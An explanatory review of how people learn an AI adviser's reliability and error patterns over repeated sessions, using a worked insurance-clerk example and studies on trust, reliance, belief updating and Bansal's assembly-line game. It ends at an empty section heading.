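# How people come to understand an AI teammate over repeated sessions

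## What people learn about an AI teammate and how it is measured

People who work with the same AI system day after day form expectations about what it will do next, which cases it handles well, and when its output needs checking. Researchers who study human-AI teams ask how fast those expectations form, whether they last from one day to the next, and whether they are right. The AI teammate may be software that recommends a decision, an agent that plays a game alongside a person, or a car that steers itself while the driver supervises.

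In a hypothetical example, an AI adviser recommends whether an insurance clerk should pay or investigate each claim, and it is right 80% of the time. The clerk can accept the recommendation or work through the file by hand, which is slow but gives the right answer. Accepting every recommendation would leave one claim in five wrong, while checking every claim would mean the adviser saves her no time. Knowing the adviser's overall accuracy doesn't help her decide which claims to check. She needs to learn which ones the adviser gets wrong. In this example, all the errors are on handwritten claims for water damage, but nobody tells her this, so she has to work it out from the outcomes.

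### The basic terms

An AI's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function that takes a case and the AI's output and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" if it isn't. The error boundary differs from the AI's decision boundary, which separates the claims the adviser labels "pay" from those it labels "investigate". A clerk could know the decision boundary perfectly without knowing which labels are wrong.

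A person's mental model of an AI teammate is the set of beliefs she uses to predict its behavior. Bansal and colleagues study a narrow form, a function that maps the features the person can see to a decision about whether to trust the AI in that case. The AI may use different features. A doctor may know that a patient skips his medication even though the electronic record doesn't mention it, and the AI may have test results the doctor hasn't read. Where the features differ, some of the AI's errors will look random to the person however long she works with it.

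Mental models can be over-generalised or over-fitted. If the clerk decides that the adviser fails on all handwritten claims, she has over-generalised and will check many files unnecessarily. If she decides that it fails only on handwritten water-damage claims from one town, she has over-fitted and will keep accepting bad advice on such claims from other towns.

A round, which many papers call a trial or an episode, is one decision, task or short game with the AI, followed by an outcome. For the clerk, a round is one claim. A session is a continuous sitting of many rounds, with hours, days or weeks before the next. A learning curve plots a measure of understanding or reliance against the number of rounds or sessions. Its plateau is the part where further experience brings no change large enough to matter, and the researcher must define how large a change matters. Retention is how much of what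 a person learned in one session remains at the start of the next. Calibration is how closely a person's estimate of the AI's reliability, or her confidence in her own understanding, matches the facts.

### Four quantities that can part company

As the clerk gains experience, she may get better at predicting what the adviser will do. Her reliance on it may change, which means she may accept its output, delegate to it, or leave it unwatched more or less often. Her trust, meaning her reported willingness to depend on it, may also change. And she may become more confident that she understands it, with or without good reason.

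People's trust in an AI teammate and their ability to predict its errors can change differently over time. Suppose two clerks, Ruth and Colin, use the same AI adviser on 100 claims in their first week and another 100 in their fourth, and it makes 20 errors each week. Before each claim they predict whether the adviser will be right, and at the end of each week they rate their trust in it from 1 to 7. Ruth's trust is 5 in both weeks, but she predicts 5 of the 20 errors in the first week and 13 in the fourth. She had no reason to change her overall opinion of the adviser, since it is still right 80% of the time, but she has a better idea of where it goes wrong. Colin's trust rises from 4 to 6, while the number of errors he predicts falls from 5 to 3. If both were asked how well they understand the adviser, Colin might well give himself the higher rating. A researcher with only the trust ratings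 would conclude that Colin had learned something and Ruth hadn't.

People can rely heavily on an AI they don't trust much. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on it anyway. This evidence comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. A review of experiments, *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), reports one study in which assertive wording made people rely on an AI more without trusting it more, and another that found no direct effect of assertiveness on reliance. The review also lists time pressure among the factors that increase dependence, so people facing a deadline may accept more of an AI's advice whatever they think of it.

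People can also form more accurate beliefs about an AI without changing how much they adjust their judgments to its advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants completed 160 rounds with an AI that answered either "over 21" or "under 21". Its "over 21" answers were right 73.3% of the time. Participants who received extra information estimated this figure at 70.9% on average, compared with 65.1% for the others, so the information made their beliefs more accurate. But it made no meaningful difference to how far they shifted their own judgments in response to the AI's recommendations. The experimenters asked about these beliefs after the last round, so the comparison cannot show whether beliefs and behaviour had changed together earlier.

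### What each measure misses

The most direct test of a person's mental model of an AI is to have them predict, before the outcome appears, what the AI will do or whether it will be right. A player may predict exactly where an AI agent will walk next without knowing whether the move is any good. When the AI is usually right, a person's overall accuracy at predicting its success can be misleading. In his first week, Colin predicted that an AI adviser would be wrong on 25 of 100 claims, and 5 of those were real errors. In his fourth week, he predicted 15 errors, and 3 were real. His total number of correct predictions, including predictions of success, rose from 65 to 71, but only because he predicted success more often. Someone who predicted success every time would have scored 80. Predictions should therefore be scored separately on the AI's successes and on its failures. Asking for a prediction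 before every round may also make people look for patterns they would otherwise have ignored.

Many studies skip the forecasts and count how often people accept the AI's advice. Suppose Ruth and Colin act on their forecasts, accepting whenever they expect the adviser to be right. In the first week both accept 75 recommendations, 60 of them right and 15 wrong. By the fourth week both accept 85:

| Week four | Ruth: AI right | Ruth: AI wrong | Colin: AI right | Colin: AI wrong |
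|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 78 | 7 | 68 | 17 |
| Overrode | 2 | 13 | 12 | 3 |

Ruth's and Colin's acceptance rates have both risen by ten points. Colin accepts 85% of the good advice and 85% of the bad, so he isn't telling them apart at all. Since checking by hand always gives the right answer here, the number of claims he settles correctly has dropped from 85 to 83, while Ruth's has gone up to 93. Ruth has moved towards appropriate reliance, which means relying on the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, but a single acceptance rate combines the cases where the AI is right with those where it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same separation formally. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation,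 then divides the loss in payoff into the part caused by following at the wrong rate and the part caused by not telling the cases apart. Ruth and Colin follow at the same rate, so the ten-claim difference between them is due entirely to how well they tell the cases apart.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected because each included some objective measure of appropriate reliance. Even in this group, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, and neither measure depends on whether the AI was right. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis also note that few studies track how reliance develops over time, which is needed to plot a learning curve.

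Even when split by whether the AI was right, the counts don't show whether people used its advice. If Ruth accepts a correct recommendation, she may have judged the adviser well, or she may have reached the same answer herself and ignored the advice. In 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments, people therefore answered first, saw the advice, and then decided again. The informative rounds are those where the person and the AI disagree, because they show whether she switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one and whether she keeps a right answer when the advice is wrong. This method works for claims and medical images, but it is hard to see how a driver could use it, since drivers can't steer first and consult the car afterwards. Committing to an answer first may also change how people take advice.

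Trust questionnaires are easy to administer, and the better ones detect changes in a system's trustworthiness. According to the review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath and colleagues validated a 12-item scale for current AI applications and a three-item short form. Scores on both shifted when the experimenters changed how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on it. But people may not act on that intention, and a high score doesn't show whether their trust is well judged. Scales also differ in what they measure. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two established scales. On the first, people estimated what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and on the second, they rated whether the way it moved made them uneasy. Someone could reasonably rate a robot well on the first and poorly on the second. Kohn, de Visser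 and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, add that researchers often write their own unvalidated questions, and that occasional ratings are a poor way to measure an attitude that shifts during use.

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* shows that a steady trust score can hide how late people will step in when a system fails. In the study, people drove repeatedly with a reliable system that still needed their supervision. Their trust rose slightly over the early drives and then stayed fairly stable. When the system failed at the end of the last drive, 86% of the drivers stepped in only after they had passed a speed limit sign too fast, and two hit the obstacle.

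Researchers can compare a report of belief from 0 to 100 ("how likely is the AI to be right?") with the AI's real accuracy, which is an advantage over a trust score. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, collected such reports from 240 people after each round of grammar checking, travel planning or questions about images, 7,200 rounds in total. They separately recorded whether people delegated to the AI and how confident people were of doing the task without help, which is easily confused with confidence in one's understanding of the AI. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), by the same three researchers, reanalyzes the data and finds that 67.3% of the changes from one report to the next were exactly zero. Those people may have learned nothing from the round, but they may equally have rounded to the nearest ten, changed their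 opinion too little to bother moving the slider, or got bored. The data don't show which, so a flat line of belief reports is weak evidence that learning has reached a plateau.

The larger problem with belief reports, at least for the clerk's purposes, is that one number describes the whole adviser. She could be perfectly calibrated by answering "80" every time without knowing how well the adviser handles handwritten claims.

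When someone supervises a machine continuously, there may be nothing to accept or reject, so researchers track where the person looks. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulator with automation that let them watch videos while the car drove. Participants spent 42% of the time looking at the video on an easy drive and 27% on a risky one. On the risky drive they also took back control more often and reported less trust, so all three measures were consistent. But that drive had heavy rain and poor visibility, and drivers might watch the road more in those conditions however much they trusted the car.

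Trust and attention to the road matched less closely after a failure. In the group whose car swerved hard into the next lane early in the drive, trust dropped at once and took time to rebuild, while attention to the road rose and then fell just as quickly. Ebinger and colleagues leave open whether that difference is real. The earlier driving studies they review have conflicting results on whether glances follow trust at all. Eye-tracking also doesn't show why a driver looks at the road, which could be because she expects trouble or because she is bored with the video.

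### Getting better at the task, or at the partner

Studies of games and team tasks usually measure a joint score, which nearly always rises with practice. But a person who plays twenty games with an AI learns about both the game and the AI. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) tested AI partners in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, and found that human performance improved with the number of trials. The paper interprets this as evidence that people were learning and adapting, which is surely right, but it leaves open how much of the improvement came from knowing the partner and how much from knowing the game.

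Swapping the partner helps separate what a person has learned about a particular AI from what they have learned more generally. Suppose a person and an AI serve 10 dishes in their first game and 18 in their twentieth. Researchers then replace the AI with another that is equally skilled but behaves differently, without retraining the person. If the score falls to 15, about three of the eight extra dishes depended on knowing the old partner. The other five came from skill at the game and whatever the person learned about AI partners in general. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the two AIs match in skill, since a weaker replacement would lower the score by itself. Researchers can also estimate the effect of knowing the partner with a control group whose members play equally many games but with a new AI each time, so they gain the practice without getting to know any one partner.

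Published studies of game-playing agents more often use only solo practice and a random order of agents. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played each kitchen layout twice alone, then played two 40-second rounds with each of four AI agents in random order. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gave people a solo tutorial and then one four-minute game with each of three agents, also in random order. Solo practice lets people do some of the task learning beforehand, and random order keeps any one agent from always benefiting from what players learned with the others. This allows a fair comparison between agents, but it cannot show how well anyone came to know a particular agent, and the 80 seconds per agent in the first study left little time for that.

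A study can also keep the partner and change the task. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) did this with pairs of people, who had to coordinate their choices in a training task and then in a new one. It recorded what each pair chose on the first and fifth try. If a pair coordinates on its first try at the new task, practice at that task cannot be the reason, but both people may have found the same choice obvious.

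The cleanest way to separate learning about the AI from learning the task is to use a task that nobody can get better at. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses a game in which players either accept an AI's verdict or pay for a correct one. The right answers are random, so players can improve only by learning where the AI errs. In most jobs, people also get better at the task itself. The insurance clerk gets better at judging claims over the months, so she will catch more of the adviser's mistakes even if she has learned nothing about the adviser.

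## How people revise their expectations after each success or failure

The insurance clerk begins a round expecting, say, that the adviser has an 80% chance of being right. The adviser recommends paying a claim, and she either accepts the recommendation or works through the file herself. When she later learns what the right decision was, she raises her expectation, lowers it or leaves it alone, and starts the next claim with that expectation.

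### A benchmark for one round

A common standard for how far an outcome should move her is the Beta–Bernoulli model. It gives the expectation that follows from probability theory when an adviser has a fixed accuracy and each round is an independent test of it:

posterior = (S·p0 + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p0 is the clerk's expectation before the first round, written as a probability, c is the number of rounds the adviser got right, and f is the number it got wrong. S is the strength of her initial expectation, counted in imaginary earlier rounds. With p0 = 0.8 and S = 10, she starts as if she had already seen the adviser get 8 of 10 claims right. The posterior is the expectation she should hold after all c + f real rounds.

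If she now sees six successes and four failures, the posterior is (8 + 6) / (10 + 10) = 0.70. That is halfway between her initial 0.8 and the 0.6 she observed, because the ten imaginary rounds count as much as the ten real ones. After n real rounds, the initial expectation has a weight of S/(S + n). With S = 10, this weight falls to a half after 10 rounds and a tenth after 90. With a weaker initial opinion, S = 2, it falls to a tenth after 18 rounds.

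The same model can be written as an update after each round. In round t, the expectation moves toward the outcome by 1/(S + t) of the distance between them, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. With S = 10, it moves an eleventh of the distance after the first outcome and a hundredth after the ninetieth. So a clerk who barely changes her expectation after the ninetieth outcome may be updating correctly.

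S differs from person to person, so researchers have to estimate it. Biswas and colleagues did this by asking participants hypothetical questions before the first round. Participants estimated how likely the AI was to be right, then said what their estimate would be after seeing one correct answer and after seeing one wrong answer. In the model, the difference between these two hypothetical estimates equals 1/(S + 1). If a clerk starts at 80% and would move up to 82% after a correct answer or down to 73% after a wrong one, the difference is 0.09, so her S is about 10.

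### How far people's reports move

Participants did ten rounds of each of the three tasks, in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one before reporting their beliefs again. These conditions favour learning because the feedback was immediate and unambiguous.

People's reports moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark. Among participants whose hypothetical answers passed Biswas and colleagues' strictest checks, reports moved 0.52 points for every point the benchmark moved. Psychologists call this under-reaction "conservatism". By the benchmark, the clerk at 80 should drop to about 73 after a failure, but at half the rate she would drop only to about 76.

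The figure depends on the estimates of S, which are unreliable. People may be poor at predicting their own reactions. If someone overestimates how much one outcome would change her expectations, her estimated S is too small, so the benchmark revision is too large and she looks conservative. Many people also gave hypothetical answers that made no sense, such as expecting more of the AI after a mistake than after a success. In the version of the analysis that the researchers later adopted as standard, 440 of the 720 sets of ten rounds have an estimated S, 216 have a stand-in value of 10, and 64 are excluded. Changing the stand-in to 5 or 20 hardly alters the slope, but that doesn't test whether the 440 estimates are accurate.

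*The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis by the same researchers, makes the idea of a uniformly cautious learner less convincing. Exactly zero change accounted for 67.3% of cases, and about another 9% were changes smaller than five points. The slope was 0.494 across all reports in the standard analysis, but 0.949 among those that changed. If the benchmark is a drop of 8 points, and one clerk drops by 8 while another stays where she is, the average drop is 4 points, half the benchmark, although neither clerk dropped by 4.

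The 0.949 comes only from reports that changed, so it doesn't show that people update almost perfectly whenever they update at all. Suppose 100 clerks each privately lower their estimate by 4 points when the benchmark is a drop of 8, but they all report in multiples of ten. If their private estimates are evenly spread, about 40 cross a rounding boundary and report a drop of 10, while the other 60 report no change. The average reported drop is 4, which matches the private change. But the 40 seem to have over-reacted and the 60 seem to have learned nothing, when all 100 learned the same amount. For this reason, Biswas and colleagues treat the 0.949 as a description of the data and not as an estimate of how fast people learn.

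Rounding can't fully explain why some participants never changed their report in any of the 30 rounds. Their reports were on average 29.5 points away from the AI's true accuracy at both the start and the end of a task, while everyone else's error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. The participants who never changed their report had seen outcomes just as surprising as the others had, so already being right doesn't explain it. They may still have learned something they didn't report, but rounding to the nearest ten would hide only a few points of change.

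Reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected. They also changed slightly more often early in a task, in 36% to 37% of cases in each of the first three rounds, compared with roughly 29% to 33% in later rounds.

People's beliefs about the AI also predicted whether they let it answer. In the original analysis by Biswas and colleagues, among people equally confident in doing the task alone, those whose belief in the AI was ten points higher had about 21% higher odds of letting it answer. Ten points more self-confidence lowered the odds by about 14%. People who are slow to revise their opinion of the AI will therefore probably be slow to change how much they delegate to it.

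### Whether failures weigh more than successes

People often say that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. The benchmark itself predicts some of this. With p0 = 0.8 and S = 10, a success raises the clerk's expectation by 1.8 points and a failure lowers it by 7.3, four times as much. If she had started at 0.95, a failure would move her 19 times as far as a success. The failure counts for more only because she expected it less. If she expected an AI to be right 30% of the time, successes would have the larger effect. So a sharp drop after an error doesn't by itself show that people are unfair to machines. To test for unfairness, researchers have to compare successes and failures that were equally surprising.

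Biswas and colleagues come close to making that comparison. For outcomes equally far from what the person expected, the odds that the report changed were 12% lower after a success than after a failure. This small difference may arise because someone already at 95 has little room to move up. They also fitted 13 models to each person's series of reports in each task. A model with separate learning rates for good and bad news fitted best in 26.1% of the series, second only to a model in which the report never changes. But when they simulated data from the good-and-bad-news model, the fitting procedure identified it only 40% of the time. The model also fits well if people over-react to successes, so its good fit doesn't show that failures weigh more.

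*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) reviews research in which people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect system is, possibly because they expect automation to be flawless and so give each error too much weight. High expectations alone wouldn't cause this. If an adviser is right 80% of the time, a benchmark learner who starts by expecting 100% lowers its estimate towards 80% and, on average, never goes below it. People who end up too low must give errors more weight than the benchmark learner does, remember them better, or start with a lower expectation than this explanation assumes. There is reasonable evidence that people give failures some extra weight, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and most of the everyday asymmetry between reactions to success and failure can be explained without it.

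### Recent outcomes and first impressions

The benchmark gives the same posterior whatever order the outcomes come in. In the clerk's case, six successes and four failures give 0.70 whether the successes come first or last. Order does affect people's estimates. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reexamines three experiments in which 260 students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each of 120 or 160 decisions, the students saw whether the adviser had been right and estimated the probability that it would be right next time. In most conditions its accuracy changed without warning, for example from 90% to 75% after 40 decisions. The latest outcome had a large effect on the students' estimates. On average, the estimates lagged behind the true accuracy and never fully caught up.

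Strickland and colleagues consider the delta rule as one alternative. It works like the step-by-step version of the benchmark, except that each outcome closes the same fraction of the gap between the current expectation and that outcome, so older outcomes gradually count for less. Suppose the clerk starts at 0.8 and closes a tenth of the gap each time, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Six successes followed by four failures leave her at 0.59, but she ends at 0.75 if the failures come first.

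A single habit could produce both this pattern and conservatism, even though the two look inconsistent. Someone who always moves her estimate a twentieth of the way toward each new outcome moves less than the benchmark with S = 10 during the first nine rounds, matches it in the tenth, and moves more from then on. She would look too cautious in an experiment with ten rounds per task and too easily swayed by the latest result in one with 160. Nobody has shown that this is why the two sets of findings differ, but it is a reason to say how many rounds people have had when describing them as slow or fast learners. Giving recent outcomes extra weight is also sensible when the AI's accuracy may change, as it did for most of these students.

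Early experience can still have a lasting effect on trust. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) had 80 people judge whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels when the split was 51 to 49. In each of 300 rounds, an automated assistant recommended an answer, and people saw the correct answer after the round. The assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 rounds for half of the people, and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. Every ten rounds, people rated how much they agreed that they could trust the system.

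People who started with the accurate assistant trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust changed detectably as accuracy rose or fell. A benchmark learner with a weak initial opinion would expect an accuracy of about 90% halfway through in the group that started with the accurate assistant, and about 60% in the other. By the end, both groups had seen 225 successes and 75 failures, so the benchmark learner would expect the same accuracy in both. But the groups' trust did not converge. Nor did the group whose assistant had become perfect end up with more trust, as it would have if people had given most weight to recent outcomes.

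Holland and Neyedli suggest that a good start made people complacent. They point out that people's accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, more strongly in the group that started with good advice. That fits heavier reliance in that group. But anyone who accepts a constant share of the advice will do better when the advice is better, so the rise and fall alone doesn't show that people had stopped paying attention. The experiment also measured trust with one statement, not with an estimate of accuracy. Some participants may have known that the assistant had got worse and still barely changed their rating, whereas the students classifying ships had to give a new probability after every outcome. That difference may partly explain why trust changed little while the students' estimates changed quickly.

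First impressions also carry over between tasks. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who ended one task with a belief ten points higher began the next with a belief three to four points higher. The researchers count this as an error, because someone who reasoned correctly would start afresh with an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, since the AI was the same and an adviser that reads claims badly may well write letters badly too. In this experiment, though, the AI's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on the next, so people who went straight from the image questions to grammar checking started with too much confidence. Initial beliefs also varied with the person. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation was associated with an initial belief 8.4 points higher. Under the benchmark with S = 10, half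 of such a gap would remain after ten rounds.

The way an AI expresses confidence also shapes first impressions. The clerk may learn both how often the adviser is right and how much it means when the adviser says "I'm certain". If several early answers with those words turn out wrong, she has reason to discount the phrase later. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) report in *REL-A.I.* that two earlier studies, by Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) and by Zhou's own group, found that people who began with an overconfident system kept making poor decisions about when to rely on it, even after its stated confidence had come to match its accuracy.

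In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues varied how confident an AI agent usually sounded. Players saw only the opening words of each answer before choosing whether to rely on it. They relied less on moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's...", when the agent usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. "I believe" suggests doubt when an agent often claims certainty, but it is the most confident phrasing a hesitant agent uses. People therefore judge each statement against what they expect from that system. If the system's early statements were misleading, the person has to relearn what its words mean as well as how accurate it is.

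### Recovery after a single malfunction

Drivers in simulators usually get over one mild malfunction within the same drive. Their reported trust dips when an automated car signals a fault, slows down and stops at the side of the road. It typically recovers after a few more minutes of faultless driving, and by the end of the drive it is about as high as among drivers who met no fault. The groups compared often have only a dozen or so people each, so these studies could miss a modest lasting difference. Severity probably matters too. In the study by Ebinger and colleagues, drivers whose car swerved hard into the next lane took longer to regain their trust. Explaining beforehand why a fault might occur, and letting drivers experience the emergency stop once, seems to reduce or prevent the dip. This makes sense if people react to how far events differ from what they expected, because drivers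 who know about the fault have already allowed for it.

Under the benchmark, an expectation of m takes m/(1 − m) successes to return to its earlier level after one failure. That is 4 successes for an expectation of 80%, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. This is hard to apply to driving because it is unclear whether a minute on an empty motorway counts as one success or fifty. A quick recovery in overall trust may be reasonable, since one mild fault is weak evidence against a car that otherwise drives well. But the driver should also form a lasting expectation about the situation in which the car failed, and a trust score doesn't measure that.

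### When people never learn the outcome

In all of these experiments, people learned whether the AI had been right. At work, the clerk may never find out, because if she pays a claim that she should have investigated, the file is closed and nobody complains.

If she never learns the outcomes, she can still compare the adviser's recommendation with her own first judgment of each claim, but agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose her first judgment is right on 90 claims out of 100 and the adviser is right on 80. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 74 claims. If the adviser is wrong on all ten claims that she gets wrong, plus ten others, they will agree on 90. The adviser is equally accurate in both cases, but it looks much better to her when it shares her mistakes. According to Biswas and colleagues, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people who received limited feedback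 on a model's performance fell back on rules of thumb that could lead them to rely on the model too much or too little.

More often the clerk learns only some outcomes, and her own decisions determine which. Suppose she accepts 80 of 100 recommendations without checking, and 10 of those are wrong. She checks the other 20 because something about them worries her, and finds that 10 are wrong. If she judges the adviser only by the recommendations she checked, she will think it is right half the time. If she also counts every accepted recommendation as correct because she heard nothing more about it, she will put the adviser's accuracy at 90%. The true figure is 80%, and handling more claims in the same way won't bring either estimate closer to it. Checking a random sample of the recommendations she accepted would bring her closer, because in a sample of 16 she would find two errors on average.

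## How many rounds it takes to learn where an AI errs

A clerk who knows that her adviser is right 80% of the time still has to learn which claims make up the other 20%. Bansal and colleagues used a game set on an assembly line to measure how people learn this. The player decides whether each passing object is defective. She sees features such as its size, colour and shape, along with a recommendation from an AI adviser called Marvin, which is right 80% of the time. She can accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which supplies the right answer. Accepting a right recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. She sees the result immediately, before the next object arrives.

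A player who accepts every recommendation earns nothing on average, because over 100 rounds she gains 80 × 4 = 320 cents and loses 20 × 16 = 320 cents. Computing everything or accepting at random also earns nothing on average. If she accepts a share a of the right recommendations and a share b of the wrong ones, she earns an average of 3.2 × (a − b) cents per round, so her score depends only on how well she tells right recommendations from wrong ones. With these payoffs, Colin would earn nothing from his 100 claims in the fourth week, because he accepted good and bad advice at the same rate. Ruth would earn $2.00, and a player who knew Marvin's error boundary perfectly would earn $3.20.

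### One worker's route to the rule

Bansal and colleagues published one worker's record from a task in which objects had three visible features. Marvin, the AI, was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those. In his doctoral dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal (2021) labels the next stage as overriding Marvin on red circles in general, which was too broad. She then lost money on small blue circles because she had connected the problem with red. She learned to override Marvin on those too, made one more mistake on a small red circle, and then treated all small circles correctly.

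She made far more wrong decisions before round 45 than after it. With an adviser that is right 80% of the time, 45 rounds contain about nine errors. The number of errors may predict how long learning would take with another AI better than the number of rounds does. If the clerk's adviser were right 98% of the time, she would need about 450 claims to see nine errors. This conversion is rough because successes also help to show where the boundary lies.

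The researchers inferred this worker's beliefs from her clicks, but she could have made the same clicks without ever forming the rule "small circles". If each feature had two values, there were only eight kinds of object, and she could have memorised that Marvin fails on two of them, small red circles and small blue circles. Showing her a small green circle would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, since a memorised list wouldn't cover it. The difference matters at work because the clerk never sees exactly the same claim twice.

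Workers as a group also improved. Bansal and colleagues measured how far workers' earnings in each round fell short of those of a player who knew the boundary, and the average shortfall shrank as the game went on. It was larger in rounds where Marvin was wrong, because a worker loses 16 cents by missing an error but gives up only 4 by checking unnecessarily. According to Bansal, the shortfall eventually reached zero for most workers.

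### More features and more complicated rules

Extra features slow learning because they add to the number of possible rules that could explain Marvin's errors. Suppose each feature has two values and the rule combines two features, as "small and circular" does. With three features, there are three possible pairs and four combinations of values for each pair, which makes 12 possible rules. With six features, there are 15 pairs and therefore 60 possible rules.

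A perfect reasoner who knew that the rule had this form would still learn it quickly. After Marvin erred on a small red circle, only three of the 12 rules would remain: small and red, small and circular, or red and circular. An error on a small blue circle would then leave only "small and circular". With six features, the first error would leave 15 rules and the second would leave six or seven on average. The worker whose results were published had seen roughly nine errors before she played well, so the number of rules can't fully explain why she took that long. She had to remember earlier objects, and she may not have known what form the rule would take. If Marvin could fail on any combination of the eight kinds of object, there would be 256 possible boundaries. With six features, there would be more than 10 billion billion.

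Bansal and colleagues varied the number of features from two to seven and compared scores over the last 50 rounds. Scores generally fell as features were added. They were also lower when Marvin failed on two separate groups of objects, such as red squares and small circles, than when he failed on one. Two groups give players more possible rules to consider. With three features, the 12 simple rules can form 66 pairs, and with six features, the 60 rules can form 1,770, although some pairs amount to a simpler rule. Two groups also make the errors harder to compare, because objects from different groups, such as a large red square and a small blue circle, may have no features in common.

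A longer rule can be easier to learn. For a given number of features, scores rose as the researchers lengthened a single rule from two conditions to six. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. If objects have six features and Marvin fails only when all six have particular values, people have just one kind of object to remember, and a single error reveals it. For the clerk, "handwritten water-damage claims from one town" might be easier to learn than "handwritten water-damage claims" if the adviser failed only on that town's claims.

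### Errors on both sides of the boundary

In the experiments described so far, Marvin always failed on objects that fitted the rule and never on others. Bansal and colleagues call such a boundary non-stochastic. They also tested three noisier versions. The average payoffs in this table follow from the error rates and the 4-cent and 16-cent stakes:

| Chance of error if the object fits the rule | Chance of error if it doesn't | Average payoff for accepting an object that fits | Average payoff for accepting one that doesn't |
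|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In all four versions, the best policy is to compute the objects that fit the rule and accept Marvin's advice on the rest. In the first three, the share of workers making the correct choice climbed towards 100% as the game went on. In the fourth, where errors fell on both sides of the boundary, the share barely improved and stayed close to 50%, the rate expected from random guessing.

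Every error is a reliable clue if Marvin errs only on objects that fit the rule, but many errors mislead if he also errs on other objects. Suppose 20 of 100 objects fit the rule. On average, Marvin will be wrong about 17 of them and 12 of the other 80, so 12 of his 29 errors will be on objects that don't fit the rule. No single outcome can rule out a possible rule, so a player has to compare error rates across many rounds to find the right one. Even a player who has found it will see the outcome contradict it 15% of the time, which may persuade her to abandon it.

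The payoffs in the fourth version also gave workers less reason to learn. Accepting an object that doesn't fit the rule earned only 1 cent on average, so someone who computed everything gave up little. The result therefore doesn't show that people can't learn such a boundary, and they might learn it with more rounds or a larger reward.

One-sided noise also caused some difficulty. When Marvin was wrong about 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, fewer than half of the workers accepted his advice in many rounds where he was right. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that noise makes it harder to trust Marvin and learn the boundary. But some of those rounds must have involved objects that fitted the rule, and overriding him on those objects was sensible even though he happened to be right.

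The fourth version is probably the closest to most real work. Besides the mismatch between the features the AI and the person use, Bansal and colleagues give two reasons why an AI's errors may look partly random. A system built to capture broad patterns will get some unusual cases wrong, and some outcomes are hard to predict from any available information. The clerk's adviser will therefore probably get some typed claims wrong and some handwritten water-damage claims right, so the steady improvement in the cleaner versions is a poor guide to how fast she will learn.

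### How much weight the experiments can bear

Each version of the game had 25 workers, recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't taking part seriously, which left about 19. But someone who tried hard and never found the rule would also score badly. Suppose 19 workers choose correctly 95% of the time by the end and the other six are still at 50%. The average for all 25 is 84%, but it rises to 95% if the six are removed. So the published curves probably overstate how well a typical person learns. The exclusion affects comparisons between versions less, because the researchers applied it to each one. It also makes the result for errors on both sides more striking, since the remaining workers were the better ones.

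Bansal's dissertation adds some supporting evidence from the same team, in further experiments run on the same platform as part of the group's work on AI updates. Scores again fell with more features and with noisier errors, and fell much more when errors occurred on both sides. Workers with a wrong or uncertain mental model scored lowest, which helps confirm that the score reflects what people understand about Marvin. Evidence from other groups seems limited, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes little earlier research comparing how different patterns of AI error affect human-AI teams.

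The game is also easier than most jobs in some respects. The player sees a short list of features and can be fairly sure that some of them matter, while a clerk might have to decide which of hundreds of details in a claim file are worth noticing. The game also gives the result after every round, so the player knows which decision it belongs to. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines the harder case of late results, and leaves open whether longer experience would make people better at working out what went wrong. It counts choices as attribution errors when they depart from the sequence expected under the AI's trained policy, but that policy wasn't necessarily the best one, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable.

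### From one answer to a different question

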